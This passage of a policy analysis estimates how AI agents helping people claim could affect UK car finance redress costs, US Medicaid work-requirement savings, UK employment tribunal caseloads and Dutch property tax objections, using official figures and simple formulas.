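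Most customers would receive the average of two amounts, the commission and an estimate of what they overpaid. The estimate assumes that a fair interest rate would have been 17 per cent lower than the rate charged, or 21 per cent lower for loans made before April 2014. For a customer who paid 10 per cent on a later loan, the fair rate would have been 8.3 per cent. Lenders would add interest to the award and cap about one payment in three.

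The FCA estimates that 12.1 million motor finance agreements qualify for compensation, with an average award of £829. The FCA's *Motor finance redress scheme* (2026), a briefing for analysts, puts the cost to firms at £7.5 billion in compensation and £1.6 billion in other costs.

### Who must claim, and what take-up costs

Lenders must assess anyone who complained before the scheme's preparation period ended, and pay those who qualify unless they opt out. Other customers must opt in. Lenders write to the ones they probably owe money, and anyone who gets no letter can claim until 31 August 2027.

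The FCA assumes that 95 per cent of eligible people who have already complained will stay in the scheme. For the rest, it starts with the 69 per cent from PPI and removes the effect of firms' letters and the publicity campaign, which leaves 58 per cent. It then adds 12 points, based on behavioural research, for a letter telling people they are probably due money, which brings the figure to 70 per cent. About a fifth of eligible agreements already had a complaint, so the FCA estimates overall take-up at 75 per cent.

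The FCA multiplies the full liability of £10.0 billion by the assumed take-up, so each percentage point is worth about £100 million.

| Take-up | Where the rate comes from | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | FCA estimate of complaints without a scheme | £5.8 billion |
| 69% | PPI | £6.9 billion |
| 74% | Scheme for British Steel pensions, which paid people unless they opted out | £7.4 billion |
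| 75% | Final rules | £7.5 billion |
| 85% | FCA consultation in 2025 | £8.5 billion |
| 95% | People who have already complained | £9.5 billion |

The final rules look cheaper than the consultation proposals, which were estimated to require £8.2 billion in compensation. According to the law firm CMS's *FCA Motor Finance Redress Scheme*, the lower take-up assumption heavily influenced the fall. At the original 85 per cent take-up, the final rules would cost £8.5 billion, more than the first estimate. The tighter rules still saved money, because the consultation proposals would have cost £9.3 billion at 75 per cent take-up under the FCA's updated data and methods.

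Lenders told the FCA that its first assumption about take-up was too high, and 75 per cent may still be too high. That is slightly above the rate for British Steel pensions, even though nobody had to opt in to that scheme. But about two-thirds of people in Massachusetts replied to a letter asking them to choose a free health plan, which is close to the 70 per cent the FCA expects to opt in.

The calculation also assumes that people who do not claim are due as much as those who do. If they are due two-thirds as much, as with Pension Credit, 75 per cent take-up would cost £8.2 billion, and an AI agent that persuaded everybody else to claim would add £1.8 billion instead of £2.5 billion.

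### The legal challenges

Lenders have not yet had to pay anyone under the scheme. Carmakers challenged it, and *Car finance payouts pushed back to 2027* (Ingham, 2026) reported in June that payments were unlikely before 2027. The law firm Courmacs Legal and the group Consumer Voice brought another challenge. The FCA asked the Upper Tribunal to strike out that challenge, accusing both of hiding their commercial motives (Holloway, 2026, *FCA Motor Finance Challenge*).

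On 2 July the tribunal suspended parts of the scheme, on terms the FCA had agreed with the four challengers. The FCA's *Motor finance consumer redress scheme* (2026) notes that firms must still follow the remaining rules. Law360's *Tribunal Ruling On FCA Car Finance Redress Adds Uncertainty* reports that the tribunal later postponed the hearing to allow expert evidence on how the FCA had calculated compensation. The hearing will now run from 16 February to 3 March 2027, and lenders need not pay before it ends, according to Wraight's *Tribunal extends motor finance challenge hearing to 3 March with redress suspended* (2026).

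Lenders may make early offers that match the scheme, but a customer who accepts one gives up any further claim (Wraight, 2026, *FCA backs early car finance offers that match scheme, with acceptance final*). The right amount of compensation is uncertain. In late November the FCA disclosed that it had misclassified some of the loans on which it based its interest rate adjustment (Business Quarter, 2026, *FCA identifies motor finance calculation errors*).

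### AI-written complaints

The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) estimated from a small sample that AI has probably contributed to up to 35 per cent of replies to its initial assessments. These replies come from people who have already complained, so the figure is weak evidence of whether AI has led more people to complain. The ombudsman found that AI made some replies clearer and can help people who struggle with writing or English. Other replies cited laws and past decisions that do not exist, and staff had to check these citations.

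Heavy use of AI in some types of case has also made people less willing to settle, so more cases go to a final decision. The claims companies and law firms that represent people use AI too, and some answered a provisional decision of six to eight pages with about 200 pages containing several errors. Lenders also receive long complaints with invented references, but the ombudsman understands that this has not yet seriously disrupted their work.

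### The ombudsman's fee for claims companies

The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Charging claims management companies and other professional representatives* explains that until April 2025 only the firm facing a complaint paid for the ombudsman's work. A lender paid a £650 case fee even if it won, so it could save money by settling a weak complaint for £300. Legal Futures' *Lawyers and CMCs face £250 fee to complain to Financial Ombudsman* reports that the Treasury had heard claims companies were using the fee to force settlements.

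The ombudsman then began to charge professional representatives £250 for each case after their first ten in a year, and refunded £175 if the complaint succeeded. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Charging professional representatives* reviews the first year of charging, excluding complaints about car loan commission.

| | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases from professional representatives | 85,230 | 7,117 |
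| Share of these upheld | 25% | 37% |
| Cases direct from customers | 156,533 | 178,215 |
| Share of these upheld | 35% | 30% |

Cases from representatives fell by 92 per cent, and the share they abandoned fell from 19 per cent to 1 per cent. The fee raised only £694,700, from 43 firms. The ombudsman concluded that the evidence did not suggest a loss of access to justice, partly because more customers came to it directly.

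Its own figures give some reason to doubt that the fee deterred only weak complaints. If it had, the number of successful complaints should have stayed about the same, but multiplying cases by the share upheld gives about 76,000 in the first year and 56,000 in the second. Nearly all of the fall came from cases with a representative. The estimate is rough because the later success rates cover only nine months, many cases were still open, and lenders may have settled some complaints earlier.

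The fee's structure helps to explain this. Suppose a claims company takes 30 per cent of each award and has a chance *p* of winning. Ignoring its other costs, a case is worth bringing if

0.3 × award × p > 75p + 250(1 − p).

For an award of £829, the average for car loans, *p* must be above 59 per cent. For £2,281, the average PPI award in late 2020, 29 per cent is enough. The fee therefore deters small claims more than large ones, and representatives told the ombudsman that they were dropping low-value cases.

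The Financial Ombudsman Service reports that representatives have paid £260 for a case they lose and £80 for one they win since April 2026, and that they brought only 1,800 cases between April and June, about 3 per cent of the total. But lenders have not seen a similar fall in the complaints that reach them first.

A customer who complains with an AI agent pays no fee, so this charge would not limit a surge in such complaints. AI-assisted complaints might explain the 14 per cent rise in direct cases and their lower success rate. But some of these people may previously have used a claims company, and the ombudsman had also spent £350,000 on advertising itself.

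### What firms pay and what the public pays

Firms pay for almost all of this, including the compensation itself and the ombudsman, which they fund through case fees and a levy (£86 million in 2026/27). The FCA also charged 18 firms for the PPI publicity campaign, according to its *Payment protection insurance complaints deadline Progress Report*. A surge in complaints therefore strains staff at the ombudsman and the FCA but adds little to public spending.

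For car loans, the FCA estimates that complaints would cost lenders £8.0 billion to handle without a compensation scheme, against £1.65 billion with one. It assumes that, without a scheme, customers would complain about 58 per cent of the 32.9 million agreements, or 19.0 million. About 12 million of these complaints would come from people who are due nothing, if they complained at the same rate as everyone else. About 6.1 million complaints would go to the ombudsman, roughly 20 times the 305,700 it received in 2024/25. Each complaint sent to the ombudsman would cost the lender £1,156 in fees, more than the average award.

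Compensation reduces tax revenue when lenders can deduct it from their taxable profits. Banks could deduct PPI compensation until 2015. They generally cannot deduct compensation now, but other lenders can. Carmakers' own finance companies account for about 42 per cent of the cost of the car loan scheme. If they deducted that share of the £7.5 billion in compensation at the 25 per cent rate of corporation tax, the Treasury would lose about £0.8 billion. The loss would be smaller if some of them had too little profit to use the deduction.

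Court cases also cost the public money. Lenders reported about 2,300 court cases a year over car loans, at a cost to them of roughly £9,400 each. The FCA's estimate covers the lenders' own costs, including court fees, but not any cost of judges and courtrooms above those fees. Customers can still reject the scheme and sue. If AI agents could draft court claims as easily as complaints, part of the work could move from a service that firms fund to courts that taxpayers help to fund.

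## Medicaid work requirements: savings that rest on missed paperwork

The 2025 US budget law, H.R.1, will require many adults on Medicaid to prove that they work or are exempt. Part of the projected savings comes from people who qualify but never submit proof. If AI agents submitted it for them, the government would lose some of those savings.

### How the rule works

The rule applies to adults aged 19 to 64 who are covered through the Medicaid expansion that most states adopted under the Affordable Care Act of 2010. This group includes about 20 million people, and its income limit for a single person was $21,597 in 2025, according to *A Closer Look at the Work Requirement Provisions* (2025), an explainer from the health policy research group KFF.

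They must do 80 hours a month of paid work, community service or a work programme, or study at least half-time. Earning $580 in a month also counts, because that is 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage. Parents of children aged 13 or under, pregnant women, people who are "medically frail" and several other groups are exempt.

The state checks people when they apply and at least every six months after that:

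1. It looks for proof in data it can already reach, such as payroll records.
2. If it finds none, it sends a notice, and the person has 30 days to show that they meet the rule or are exempt.
3. If they don't, the state refuses the application or ends their cover. They can apply again, but must then pass the same check.

Someone who loses Medicaid this way also cannot get the tax credits that make private insurance affordable, so one unanswered notice can leave them with no insurance.

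The law requires states to start enforcing work requirements by 1 January 2027. Nebraska began in May 2026, and Iowa was due to follow on 1 December. On 13 November the administration offered states six more months before they have to cut anyone off (Landi, 2026, *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*). States have until 11 December to decide, and about a dozen had said by late November that they would use the extra time (ABC News, 2026, *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements*). The Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, want to reverse the changes.

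### What the official forecasts assume

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which forecasts the cost of laws for Congress, expects the work requirement to save the federal government $326 billion over ten years, more than a third of the law's $911 billion in Medicaid cuts. CBO's *Estimated Effects on the Number of Uninsured People in 2034* (2025), a letter about an earlier version of the bill, estimated that the requirement would apply to 18.5 million people a year and that 5.2 million fewer adults would have Medicaid in 2034. For the law as passed, HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers, reports a CBO estimate of 5.3 million more uninsured people in 2034.

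CBO's letter gives one total for coverage losses and does not separate people who don't meet the work requirement from people who meet it but fail to prove it. Republicans on the House Budget Committee (2025) described the uninsured in the earlier estimate as able-bodied adults "who choose to not meet" modest requirements. But KFF notes that CBO had previously cited research finding that many people in Arkansas did not know about the rule or found it too onerous to prove they complied.

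The forecast seems to depend heavily on when a state asks for proof. In 2023 CBO estimated that a similar proposal would save $109 billion, leave 600,000 people uninsured and not change the hours people worked. Democrats later asked for an estimate modelled on Georgia, which checks people before enrolling them. Axios (2025) reported a preliminary estimate of $260 billion in savings and 2.5 million people uninsured. Checking applicants lets a state keep people from enrolling, rather than having to remove them later.

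A clearer breakdown comes from CMS's *Medicaid Program Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026), the detailed federal rule. CMS here is the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that oversees Medicaid. Its assumptions work out as follows for every 1,000 adults in the group:

| | People |
|---|---|
| Exempt because of their circumstances or a short-term hardship | 260 |
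| Have to meet the rule | 740 |
| Do not meet it and lose cover (12% of the 740) | 89 |
| Meet it or are exempt, but lose cover over paperwork (7% of the other 911) | 64 |
| Lose cover in total | 153 |

About 42 per cent of the people who lose cover would be entitled to keep it. CMS projects that Medicaid will lose 3.1 to 3.3 million enrollees a year once the rule is in full effect. At that rate, about 1.3 million people entitled to cover would lose it because of paperwork. CMS estimates ten-year savings of $350.3 billion for the federal government and $41.6 billion for the states.

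Most outside estimates are higher than CBO's. The Urban Institute, a research group, projects that between 4.9 and 10.1 million people could lose cover in 2028, according to The Washington Times (2026). But *CBO likely overestimates effects of Medicaid reforms*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, objects that CBO's projections rest on the experience of only two states.

### Arkansas and Georgia

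Arkansas introduced a work requirement in 2018, and about 18,000 people lost Medicaid coverage before a court stopped it the following year. Sommers and colleagues (2019), in *Medicaid Work Requirements — Results from the First Year in Arkansas*, surveyed low-income adults there and in three comparison states. They found that employment did not rise. More than 95 per cent of the people the policy targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt, but a third had heard nothing about it.

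If the whole country lost people at the Arkansas rate, 39 per cent of the group would lose cover, according to *Medicaid Work Requirements Will Take Away Coverage From Millions* by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a research group that opposes the requirement. CBPP calculates that only 13 per cent of the group neither worked in the past year nor had a possible ground for exemption. Even if all of them lost cover, two in three of the losses would fall on people who had worked in the past year or might be exempt, compared with 42 per cent in CMS's assumptions. CBPP's share may be too high, because someone who worked at some point in a year has not necessarily worked 80 hours in the month a state checks.

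Georgia offers Medicaid cover to some adults who prove 80 hours of activity when they apply. A year after the programme opened in July 2023, a little over 4,000 people had enrolled, compared with the 25,000 or so the state had expected. The state's interim evaluation found that the requirement significantly reduced enrolment, especially among people aged 50 to 64, according to KFF. This evidence is harder to interpret than Arkansas's because nobody knows how many of the people who did not apply would have met the requirement.

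Supporters of the rule expect it to move people into work. CMS cites research linking employment with better health, and estimates that 1.0 to 4.4 million more people would work, study or volunteer, depending on how strictly states apply the rule. But these figures follow from the share of people CMS assumes will comply, and CMS sets aside the results from Arkansas and Georgia as not directly applicable. Ku (2026), in *The Administration’s Flawed and Misleading Claims About Medicaid Work Requirements*, calls the analysis "untethered from the evidence". CBO concluded in 2023 that a requirement of this kind would have a negligible effect on employment, though CBO had evidence only from Arkansas, according to *Medicaid work requirements would have ‘negligible effect on employment,’ CBO says* (Becker's).

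Whether work requirements raise employment matters less for a forecast about AI agents, because people who take a job and prove it keep their coverage with or without an agent.

### Lost renewals after the pandemic and new enrolment in 2014

CMS took its paperwork figure from ordinary renewals. During the pandemic, Congress gave states extra money on condition that they removed almost nobody from Medicaid. States began checking eligibility again in spring 2023, and by autumn 2024 they had ended coverage for more than 25 million people. According to KFF's running count, about seven in ten of these people lost coverage for procedural reasons, such as an unreturned form. Some had moved to other insurance, and others later returned to Medicaid.

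In the latest twelve months of data, about 12 per cent of people lost cover for procedural reasons at their annual renewal. CMS assumes that around half of them still qualified. It then applies that loss to two or four checks a year instead of one, and subtracts half of the result for people who would have dropped out at routine renewals anyway, which gives a final figure of 7 per cent.

About half the states widened Medicaid in January 2014, and the publicity and a simpler application also brought in many people who had qualified for years. Frean, Gruber and Sommers (2017), in *Premium Subsidies, the Mandate, and Medicaid Expansion*, estimated that Medicaid accounted for 60 per cent of the gains in insurance that their model could explain. Half of that came from people who were already eligible, including in states that had not widened the programme, so this "woodwork effect" produced about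 30 per cent of the explained gains.

Hudson and Moriya (2017), in *Medicaid Expansion for Adults Had Measurable 'Welcome Mat' Effects on Their Children*, found that expanding Medicaid for adults also led 710,000 low-income children to gain public coverage. The increase was largest, at 5.7 percentage points, among children whose parents had just become eligible. An AI agent that kept a parent enrolled might similarly find that a child or partner qualified for a benefit.

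The woodwork effect cost states more per dollar of care than the expansion itself. The federal government at first paid the whole cost for newly eligible adults, but only its usual share, between half and about three-quarters, for people who had already been eligible. For adults under the new work rule, it pays 90 per cent in most cases. When a qualified person loses coverage over paperwork, the state therefore keeps only about a tenth of the saving, so it has less reason than the federal government to object if an AI agent keeps that person enrolled.

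### How much of the saving agents could undo

The effect on the projected saving is

lost saving = S × w × r,

where *S* is the projected saving, *w* is the share of the people losing cover who are entitled to keep it, and *r* is the share of those people whom agents keep enrolled. With CMS's figures and *r* at 25 per cent,

$350.3 billion × (64 ÷ 153) × 0.25 = $37 billion.

That is about a tenth of the federal saving over ten years, and means roughly 330,000 more people covered in a typical year. The table repeats the calculation with CBO's $326 billion and CBPP's estimate that two-thirds of the coverage losses are wrongful.

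| Share of wrongful losses that agents prevent | CMS figures | CBO saving, CBPP share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $15 billion (4%) | $22 billion (7%) |
| 25% | $37 billion (10%) | $54 billion (17%) |
| 50% | $73 billion (21%) | $109 billion (33%) |

No trial supports a particular value of *r*. The low case is close to the result of Pennsylvania's phone help, which enrolled 12 of every 100 non-claimants, but people at risk of losing Medicaid should be easier to reach because they have already applied once and have an obvious loss to avoid. An agent with access to someone's email and payslips could answer many letters like those that about a third of people in Massachusetts left unanswered, so 25 per cent seems a fair central assumption. The high case would require most affected people to use an agent regularly, and the calculation assumes that agents are fully effective from the first day.

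The people who miss the paperwork may also cost less to insure than the average enrollee. In Massachusetts, those who did not reply cost 44 per cent less. If that held here, the $37 billion would fall to about $20 billion, although the rule would also save less than CMS projects. CMS considered reasons why the people who leave might cost more or less than average and made no adjustment. People who lose cover because they could not document an illness would probably cost more than average.

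CMS's count excludes qualified people who would have dropped out at routine renewals anyway. By its own method, this group is as large as the 64 in 1,000 it counts. Agents that answered every renewal notice would keep these people enrolled too, so the extra federal spending could be close to twice the lost saving, or about $73 billion in the central case.

Agents could also affect the 89 in 1,000 who do not meet the rule. Some may have an exemption they haven't heard of, and others could use an agent to find a course or a volunteering place. Some could also make false declarations, since the agents that Propel tested on food stamp forms guessed when they lacked an answer. False declarations would threaten the projected saving most in states that accept a person's word.

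### How states and vendors are preparing

Good data matching would shrink the paperwork losses even without agents. If a state can see from payroll records that someone earned $580, it never sends the notice. CBPP's *A Guide to Reducing Coverage Losses Through Effective Implementation* also recommends using food stamp records and income checks that people consent to. Records are weakest for self-employment and volunteering, so an agent that collected invoices or a letter from a charity would help most there.

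CMS (2026) promotes automation and real-time verification, and lists $200 million in federal grants and more than $600 million of support from technology vendors. KFF Health News' *Trump’s Medicaid Work Rules Force States To Scrap Plans and Rework Systems* reports that Deloitte, Accenture and Optum promised discounts through 2028, but that states had to rework their plans after the rule came out in June. Among 21 states that had filed plans, new systems cost an average of $12.2 million, with a range of $1 million to $47 million. CMS expects total costs of $1.52 billion by 2036, less than half a per cent of the projected saving. If the systems work better than CMS assumes, they will reduce that saving in the same way as agents would.

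Illness is much harder to confirm by matching records. Nebraska exempts people automatically when their medical records show, for example, a cancer diagnosis together with a recent hospital stay, according to Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026). The state's list of qualifying codes runs to more than 300 pages, but critics said it left out some codes for cancer, heart failure and HIV, Healthcare Dive reported. The federal rule has since narrowed the definition of frailty. Axios' *Medicaid's work requirement crunch arrives* (2026) reported that about half the states sued over this and that a judge declined to halt the rule.

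A survey in Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *The New Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Are Here* (2026) found that 29 of 43 states planned to rely on people's own statements where they had no data. The rule allows this only through 2027, and only when reliable data are missing. KFF's *CMS Requires More Restrictive Definition of Medical Frailty* explains that from January 2028 states must ask for documents, except that people can declare frailty once in each enrolment period. At least six states will demand proof of illness from the start, according to ABC News' *As work requirements kick in for Medicaid* (2026). An agent can request medical records and draft a doctor's letter, but the doctor still has to sign it. The paperwork will therefore probably become heavier just as agents become more capable, and more people could need an agent in 2028.

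### Nebraska's first figures and the results due in 2027

Nebraska applied the work requirement to new applicants from May 2026 and to existing enrollees from July. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) counts at least 1,090 people who lost or were refused coverage. Of those who lost it at renewal, 92 per cent had not supplied information the state asked for. Another 4,434 applicants failed to enrol for "any other reason", which may include missed paperwork.

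These percentages do not show how many of the people qualified, since someone who isn't working may also ignore the notice. But the results for people who kept their cover show that data can settle many cases. Of the 2,449 people renewed because they were active enough, 97 per cent met the income test, which a state can often check without asking them. Of everyone who kept cover, 61 per cent were exempt, mostly because they were parents or frail.

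Nebraska is likely to look better than other states. It accepted people's own statements at first, and KFF's *A Closer Look at Nebraska* found that the state already renewed and processed claims at least as well as the national average. The same law also extended the work requirement for food stamps, and the number of recipients fell by 14 per cent, from 41.7 million in June 2025 to 35.9 million in August 2026, faster than CBO had expected. In Arizona it fell by about half, and officials blamed the state's difficulty in implementing the new rules. Chatbots that could explain the rules were widely available throughout, which suggests that chatbots alone will not prevent large losses of Medicaid.

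States that take the optional delay could provide useful evidence, because they must still work out who meets the rule but can leave everyone covered until July 2027. Researchers could use these states' records to count the people who would have been removed, then follow up to find how many of them qualified. They could also compare enrolment there with enrolment in states that enforce the rule from January. A state that starts in July will not have checked everyone until about the end of the year, because people come up for renewal at different times.

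States would have to publish the share of people who answer a notice within 30 days and the share of answers they accept before anyone could detect an effect of agents. If both shares rose over 2027, agents might be helping people supply good evidence, although better letters and call centres could have the same effect. If the share of people answering rose while the share of answers accepted fell, that would suggest more weak or mistaken submissions.

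Nebraska's Medicaid director has called appeals the "ultimate bellwether" of whether the state is removing people wrongly. But people who never opened the notice are unlikely to appeal, so that measure will miss them. If AI agents make appeals easier, the number of appeals could also rise while the state's decisions improve. The share of people who return to Medicaid within a few months of losing it would be harder to distort, because everyone who returns has to pass the check again.

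## Fees and limits on claims: British employment tribunals and Dutch property tax

The US government expects missed paperwork to lower its Medicaid spending. Other governments have reduced claims more directly, by charging claimants or cutting what intermediaries earn. From 2013 to 2017, Britain charged workers who took an employer to a tribunal. The Netherlands later cut the payments to firms that challenged property valuations on owners' behalf. Claims fell sharply in both countries, but only a fee on claimants would affect someone who uses a free AI agent.

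### The British tribunal fees

Employment tribunals decide disputes over matters such as unpaid wages, unfair dismissal and discrimination. Bringing a claim was free until 29 July 2013, when ministers introduced fees. According to the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), ministers wanted to move some of the cost of the tribunals from taxpayers to tribunal users, encourage earlier settlements and deter weak claims.

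| | Simple claim, such as unpaid wages | Complex claim, such as unfair dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Fee to start | £160 | £250 |
| Fee before the hearing | £230 | £950 |
| Total | £390 | £1,200 |

The employment tribunal fee did not depend on the sum at stake, whereas a county court claim for up to £300 cost £50. People on low incomes could pay less or nothing, but only if they and their partner had under £3,000 in savings, so a redundancy payment could disqualify someone.

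The government modelled a fall in claims of 1 to 5 per cent for every £100 of fee. Even at the higher rate, simple claims would have fallen by only about 20 per cent. Before the fees, tribunals received an average of 48,000 claims a quarter. Between April and June 2014 they received 8,540, according to Personnel Today's *Unison given go-ahead for new judicial review into employment tribunal fees*. Over the long term, claims fell by 66 to 70 per cent, and simple claims fell more steeply than complex ones. The Ministry of Justice calculated that an improving economy would have reduced individual claims by only about 8 per cent.

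The forecasters badly underestimated how strongly people respond to the cost of claiming. AI agents make claiming easier, so forecasts could underestimate the response to them too. But the online form for Pension Credit did not visibly raise take-up, which suggests that saving people effort has less effect than charging them money.

### Which claims the fees deterred

Tribunals normally ordered an employer who lost to refund the worker's fee. But many employers did not pay. Even after enforcement action, only 49 per cent of successful claimants received their full award, and 35 per cent received nothing. Ignoring settlements and part payments, a claim was worth bringing if

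p × c × (A + F) > F.

Here *p* is the chance of winning, *c* is the chance that the employer then pays, *A* is the award and *F* is the fee. With *c* at 0.49, a worker owed £500 in wages needed a chance of winning above 89 per cent to justify the £390 fee. A worker with a discrimination claim worth £13,760 needed a chance above 16 per cent to justify the £1,200 fee. The fees therefore discouraged strong small claims more than weak large ones.

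As this would predict, the median award in successful race discrimination claims rose from £4,831 in 2012/13 to £13,760 in 2015/16, and the share of awards under £3,000 fell from 34 to 8 per cent.

The success rate fell after the fees were introduced, though it should have risen if they had mainly deterred weak claims. The government accepted that there was no basis for concluding that only stronger cases remained. Employers could also have lowered the success rate by settling strong cases early, but the share of claims settled through the conciliation service Acas went from 33 per cent before the fees to 31 per cent in 2015/16. Some commentators thought employers were waiting to see whether the worker would pay the fee.

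The fees also raised less than expected. The government had hoped to recover about a third of the tribunals' costs, but recovered 17 per cent in 2014/15 and 19 per cent in 2015/16, or 13 per cent after discounts for people on low incomes. It had expected 77 per cent of claimants to qualify for a discount, but by 2016 about 29 per cent were getting one.

### Why the Supreme Court ended the fees

The trade union UNISON challenged the fees, and in July 2017 the Supreme Court unanimously quashed them. The judges accepted that a government may charge for tribunals and try to deter hopeless cases. But the 2007 Act under which a minister had set these fees did not authorise him to prevent people from reaching a tribunal. The court therefore asked whether there was a real risk that the fees prevented this, and did not require UNISON to produce a worker who had been unable to pay.

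The judges found such a risk for two reasons. First, some people could not reasonably afford the fees. A couple on the minimum wage with two children would have had to stop spending on things like clothes and social activities for about a month to pay for a claim. The ministry estimated that about 8,000 of the 83,000 people who notified Acas of a dispute in 2014/15 might have dropped their claim because of the cost. Second, the fees made many small claims pointless, even for people who could pay.

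The UK Supreme Court found that the government had failed to show it needed such high fees. The government had argued that lower fees would bring in less money, but the court pointed out that revenue also depends on how many people still claim. It also criticised ministers for ignoring the public benefit when workers enforce their rights. The court found that the higher fee also indirectly discriminated against women, because a higher proportion of women brought complex claims.

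UNISON expected the government to refund more than £27 million in fees, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Union wins Supreme Court battle over imposition of fees in employment tribunals* (2017). A smaller fee with wider discounts that rose with the value of the claim might survive a similar challenge, especially if Parliament expressly approved it. Ford argues in *Employment Tribunal Fees and the Rule of Law* that the Supreme Court's judgment has significant implications for any system that relies on individuals to enforce employment or social rights. That would probably include benefit appeals.

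### The tribunal backlog since 2025

Employment tribunals received 50,000 claims from individuals in 2025/26 and completed 26,000 (Harris, *Employment Tribunal Backlog Continues to Grow*, 2026). At the end of March, 64,000 were waiting, 55 per cent more than a year earlier. By the end of June the backlog was 70,000, the highest on record, though that figure may be about 3 per cent too high (Ministry of Justice, *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly*, 2026). Completing those claims at the 2025/26 pace would take about 2.7 years. Some hearings are already set for 2030 (Law Gazette, *The low down*, 2026). Another 467,000 claims come from groups, often against a single large employer.

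*Employment Tribunals in crisis*, by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, attributes the backlog to a loss of judges, whose number fell by about 19 per cent from its 2022 level, and finds little evidence that workers are bringing more claims. But its data stop in 2025. In 2025/26, new claims rose by 39 per cent and completions fell by 12 per cent, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal* (2026). These changes imply about 36,000 new claims and 29,500 completions the year before. At those levels the backlog would have grown by about 6,500 in 2025/26, but it grew by about 24,000. Extra claims account for about 14,000 of the difference and fewer completions for about 3,500.

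The shortage of judges still matters because it leaves the tribunals unable to absorb a surge in claims. They tried to fill 36 judicial posts and filled 25.5, with the entire shortfall in London, according to didlaw's *The latest news from the National Employment Tribunal User Group* (2026).

The clearest sign of AI use is the rise in applications for interim relief, an order that can make an employer reinstate a dismissed worker or keep paying them while the case continues. The presidents of the employment tribunals say they used to see about 20 applications a year, and that most offices now each receive about 20 a month, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*. They think AI is "likely behind" this increase, as well as more complex claims and inflated estimates of losses. A shortage of judges cannot explain a hundredfold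 rise in applications for a remedy that few workers had heard of.

But a hundredfold rise from 20 is only about 2,000 applications a year, equal to 4 per cent of individual claims. The rise is strong evidence that AI has changed what workers ask for, but much weaker evidence that AI brought in the 14,000 extra claims. The Economist's *How AI is breaking the British state* attributes the 55 per cent rise in the backlog "in large part" to AI. In March 2026 a justice minister told Parliament only that the government knew of the growing use of AI and that some stakeholders had reported claimants using it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Employment Tribunals Service* (2026).

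Judges disagree about the quality of AI-written documents. One tribunal judge found them long, repetitive and hard to follow in places. But Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, said that AI often makes submissions from people without lawyers more concise, the Law Gazette reported.

From January 2027, workers will qualify for protection against unfair dismissal sooner and compensation will no longer be capped, which will add to the pressure on tribunals. These changes cannot explain the surge in 2025/26, but they will make AI's effect harder to isolate from then on.

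Benefit appeals have also jumped. They were fairly stable from 2022 until September 2025, then reached 46,000 between April and June 2026, 55 per cent more than a year earlier. Appeals about Personal Independence Payment rose by 52 per cent even though refusals seem to have fallen since their peak, which makes AI a more plausible cause. A faster flow of decisions from the internal reviews that precede appeals could also explain the rise. Claimants won 60 per cent of the appeals decided at a hearing, the same as a year before, but many of those appeals began before the surge.

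Ministers have not brought fees back so far. In 2024 the previous government proposed a flat £55 fee for each tribunal claim, with help for people on low incomes, but the consultation lapsed when the government changed that July, the Law Gazette reported. The idea resurfaced in spending talks the following year (HR Grapevine, *'A basic right'*, 2025). In October 2025 the Justice Secretary, David Lammy, ruled it out and promised that tribunals would stay free (Law Gazette, 2025).

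A £55 fee would raise at most £2.75 million a year from 50,000 claims. It would deter far fewer good claims than the old fees did. By the formula above, a worker owed £500 would need a 20 per cent chance of winning, compared with 89 per cent under the old fees.

The tribunals have limited the work per case instead. Guidance in June 2026 capped most interim relief hearings at three hours, including one hour for the judge to read the papers, according to Canadian Lawyer's *UK employment tribunals tighten interim relief rules amid AI-driven surge in claims*. If the parties send more than a judge can read in that time, the judge can make them choose the most important documents. A tribunal can also order a claimant to pay costs for a hopeless claim or unreasonable conduct, though it rarely does. McIlveen's (2026) *Grapple Law AI Claim Generators and What Respondent Solicitors Need to Know* advises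 employers' lawyers to warn claimants about costs orders when AI-written letters become excessive.

### Dutch firms that objected for nothing

Dutch municipalities estimate the market value of every property each year. In 2026 the average home was worth €439,000, according to DutchNews.nl's *Official home values rise 10% as Utrecht overtakes Noord-Holland* (2026). The value affects municipal property tax, the regional water board levy and part of income tax, so a successful objection can lower several bills.

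Many owners objected through "no cure, no pay" firms. COELO's *Kostenvergoeding volgens Bpb en de woz-beschikking* (2021), a report by a research centre on local government finance, explains that homeowners often paid such a firm nothing, whatever the outcome. The firm's income came from the municipality, which had to reimburse the cost of representation when an objection succeeded.

The rules suited firms that could object in bulk. The municipality has to show that its valuation is right, and *No cure no pay in WOZ en BPM serieus probleem* (2021), in a Dutch tax journal, explains that this is hard because computers value homes in large batches but officials have to defend the figure for each house separately.

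A minister confirmed to the Tweede Kamer (2022), the lower house of parliament, that objections to home valuations rose from 160,000 in 2015 to 204,000 in 2019. According to the MPs' question, the firms filed 17 per cent of them in 2015 and 43 per cent in 2019. If those shares are right, the firms' objections rose from about 27,000 to 88,000 while all others fell from about 133,000 to 116,000, so the firms were partly replacing objections that owners would have made themselves.

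Numbers peaked in 2023, after home values rose 17 per cent in a year. The table uses figures from the Waarderingskamer's *Staat van de WOZ 2026* (2026), an annual letter from the body that supervises valuations.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in home values | 17.0% | 2.8% | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| Homes with an objection from a firm | 305,000 | 188,000 | 154,000 | 36,000 |
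| Homes with any other objection | 380,000 | 167,000 | 132,000 | 184,000 |
| Costs repaid by municipalities | €41 million | €32 million | €14.5 million | – |

A third of all objections to home values succeeded in 2023. If the firms' objections succeeded at the same rate, municipalities paid about €380 for each success, including court cases. The owner's gain was usually much smaller. For example, if the taxes on a home came to 0.2 per cent of its value, reducing that value by €25,000 would save the owner €50 a year.

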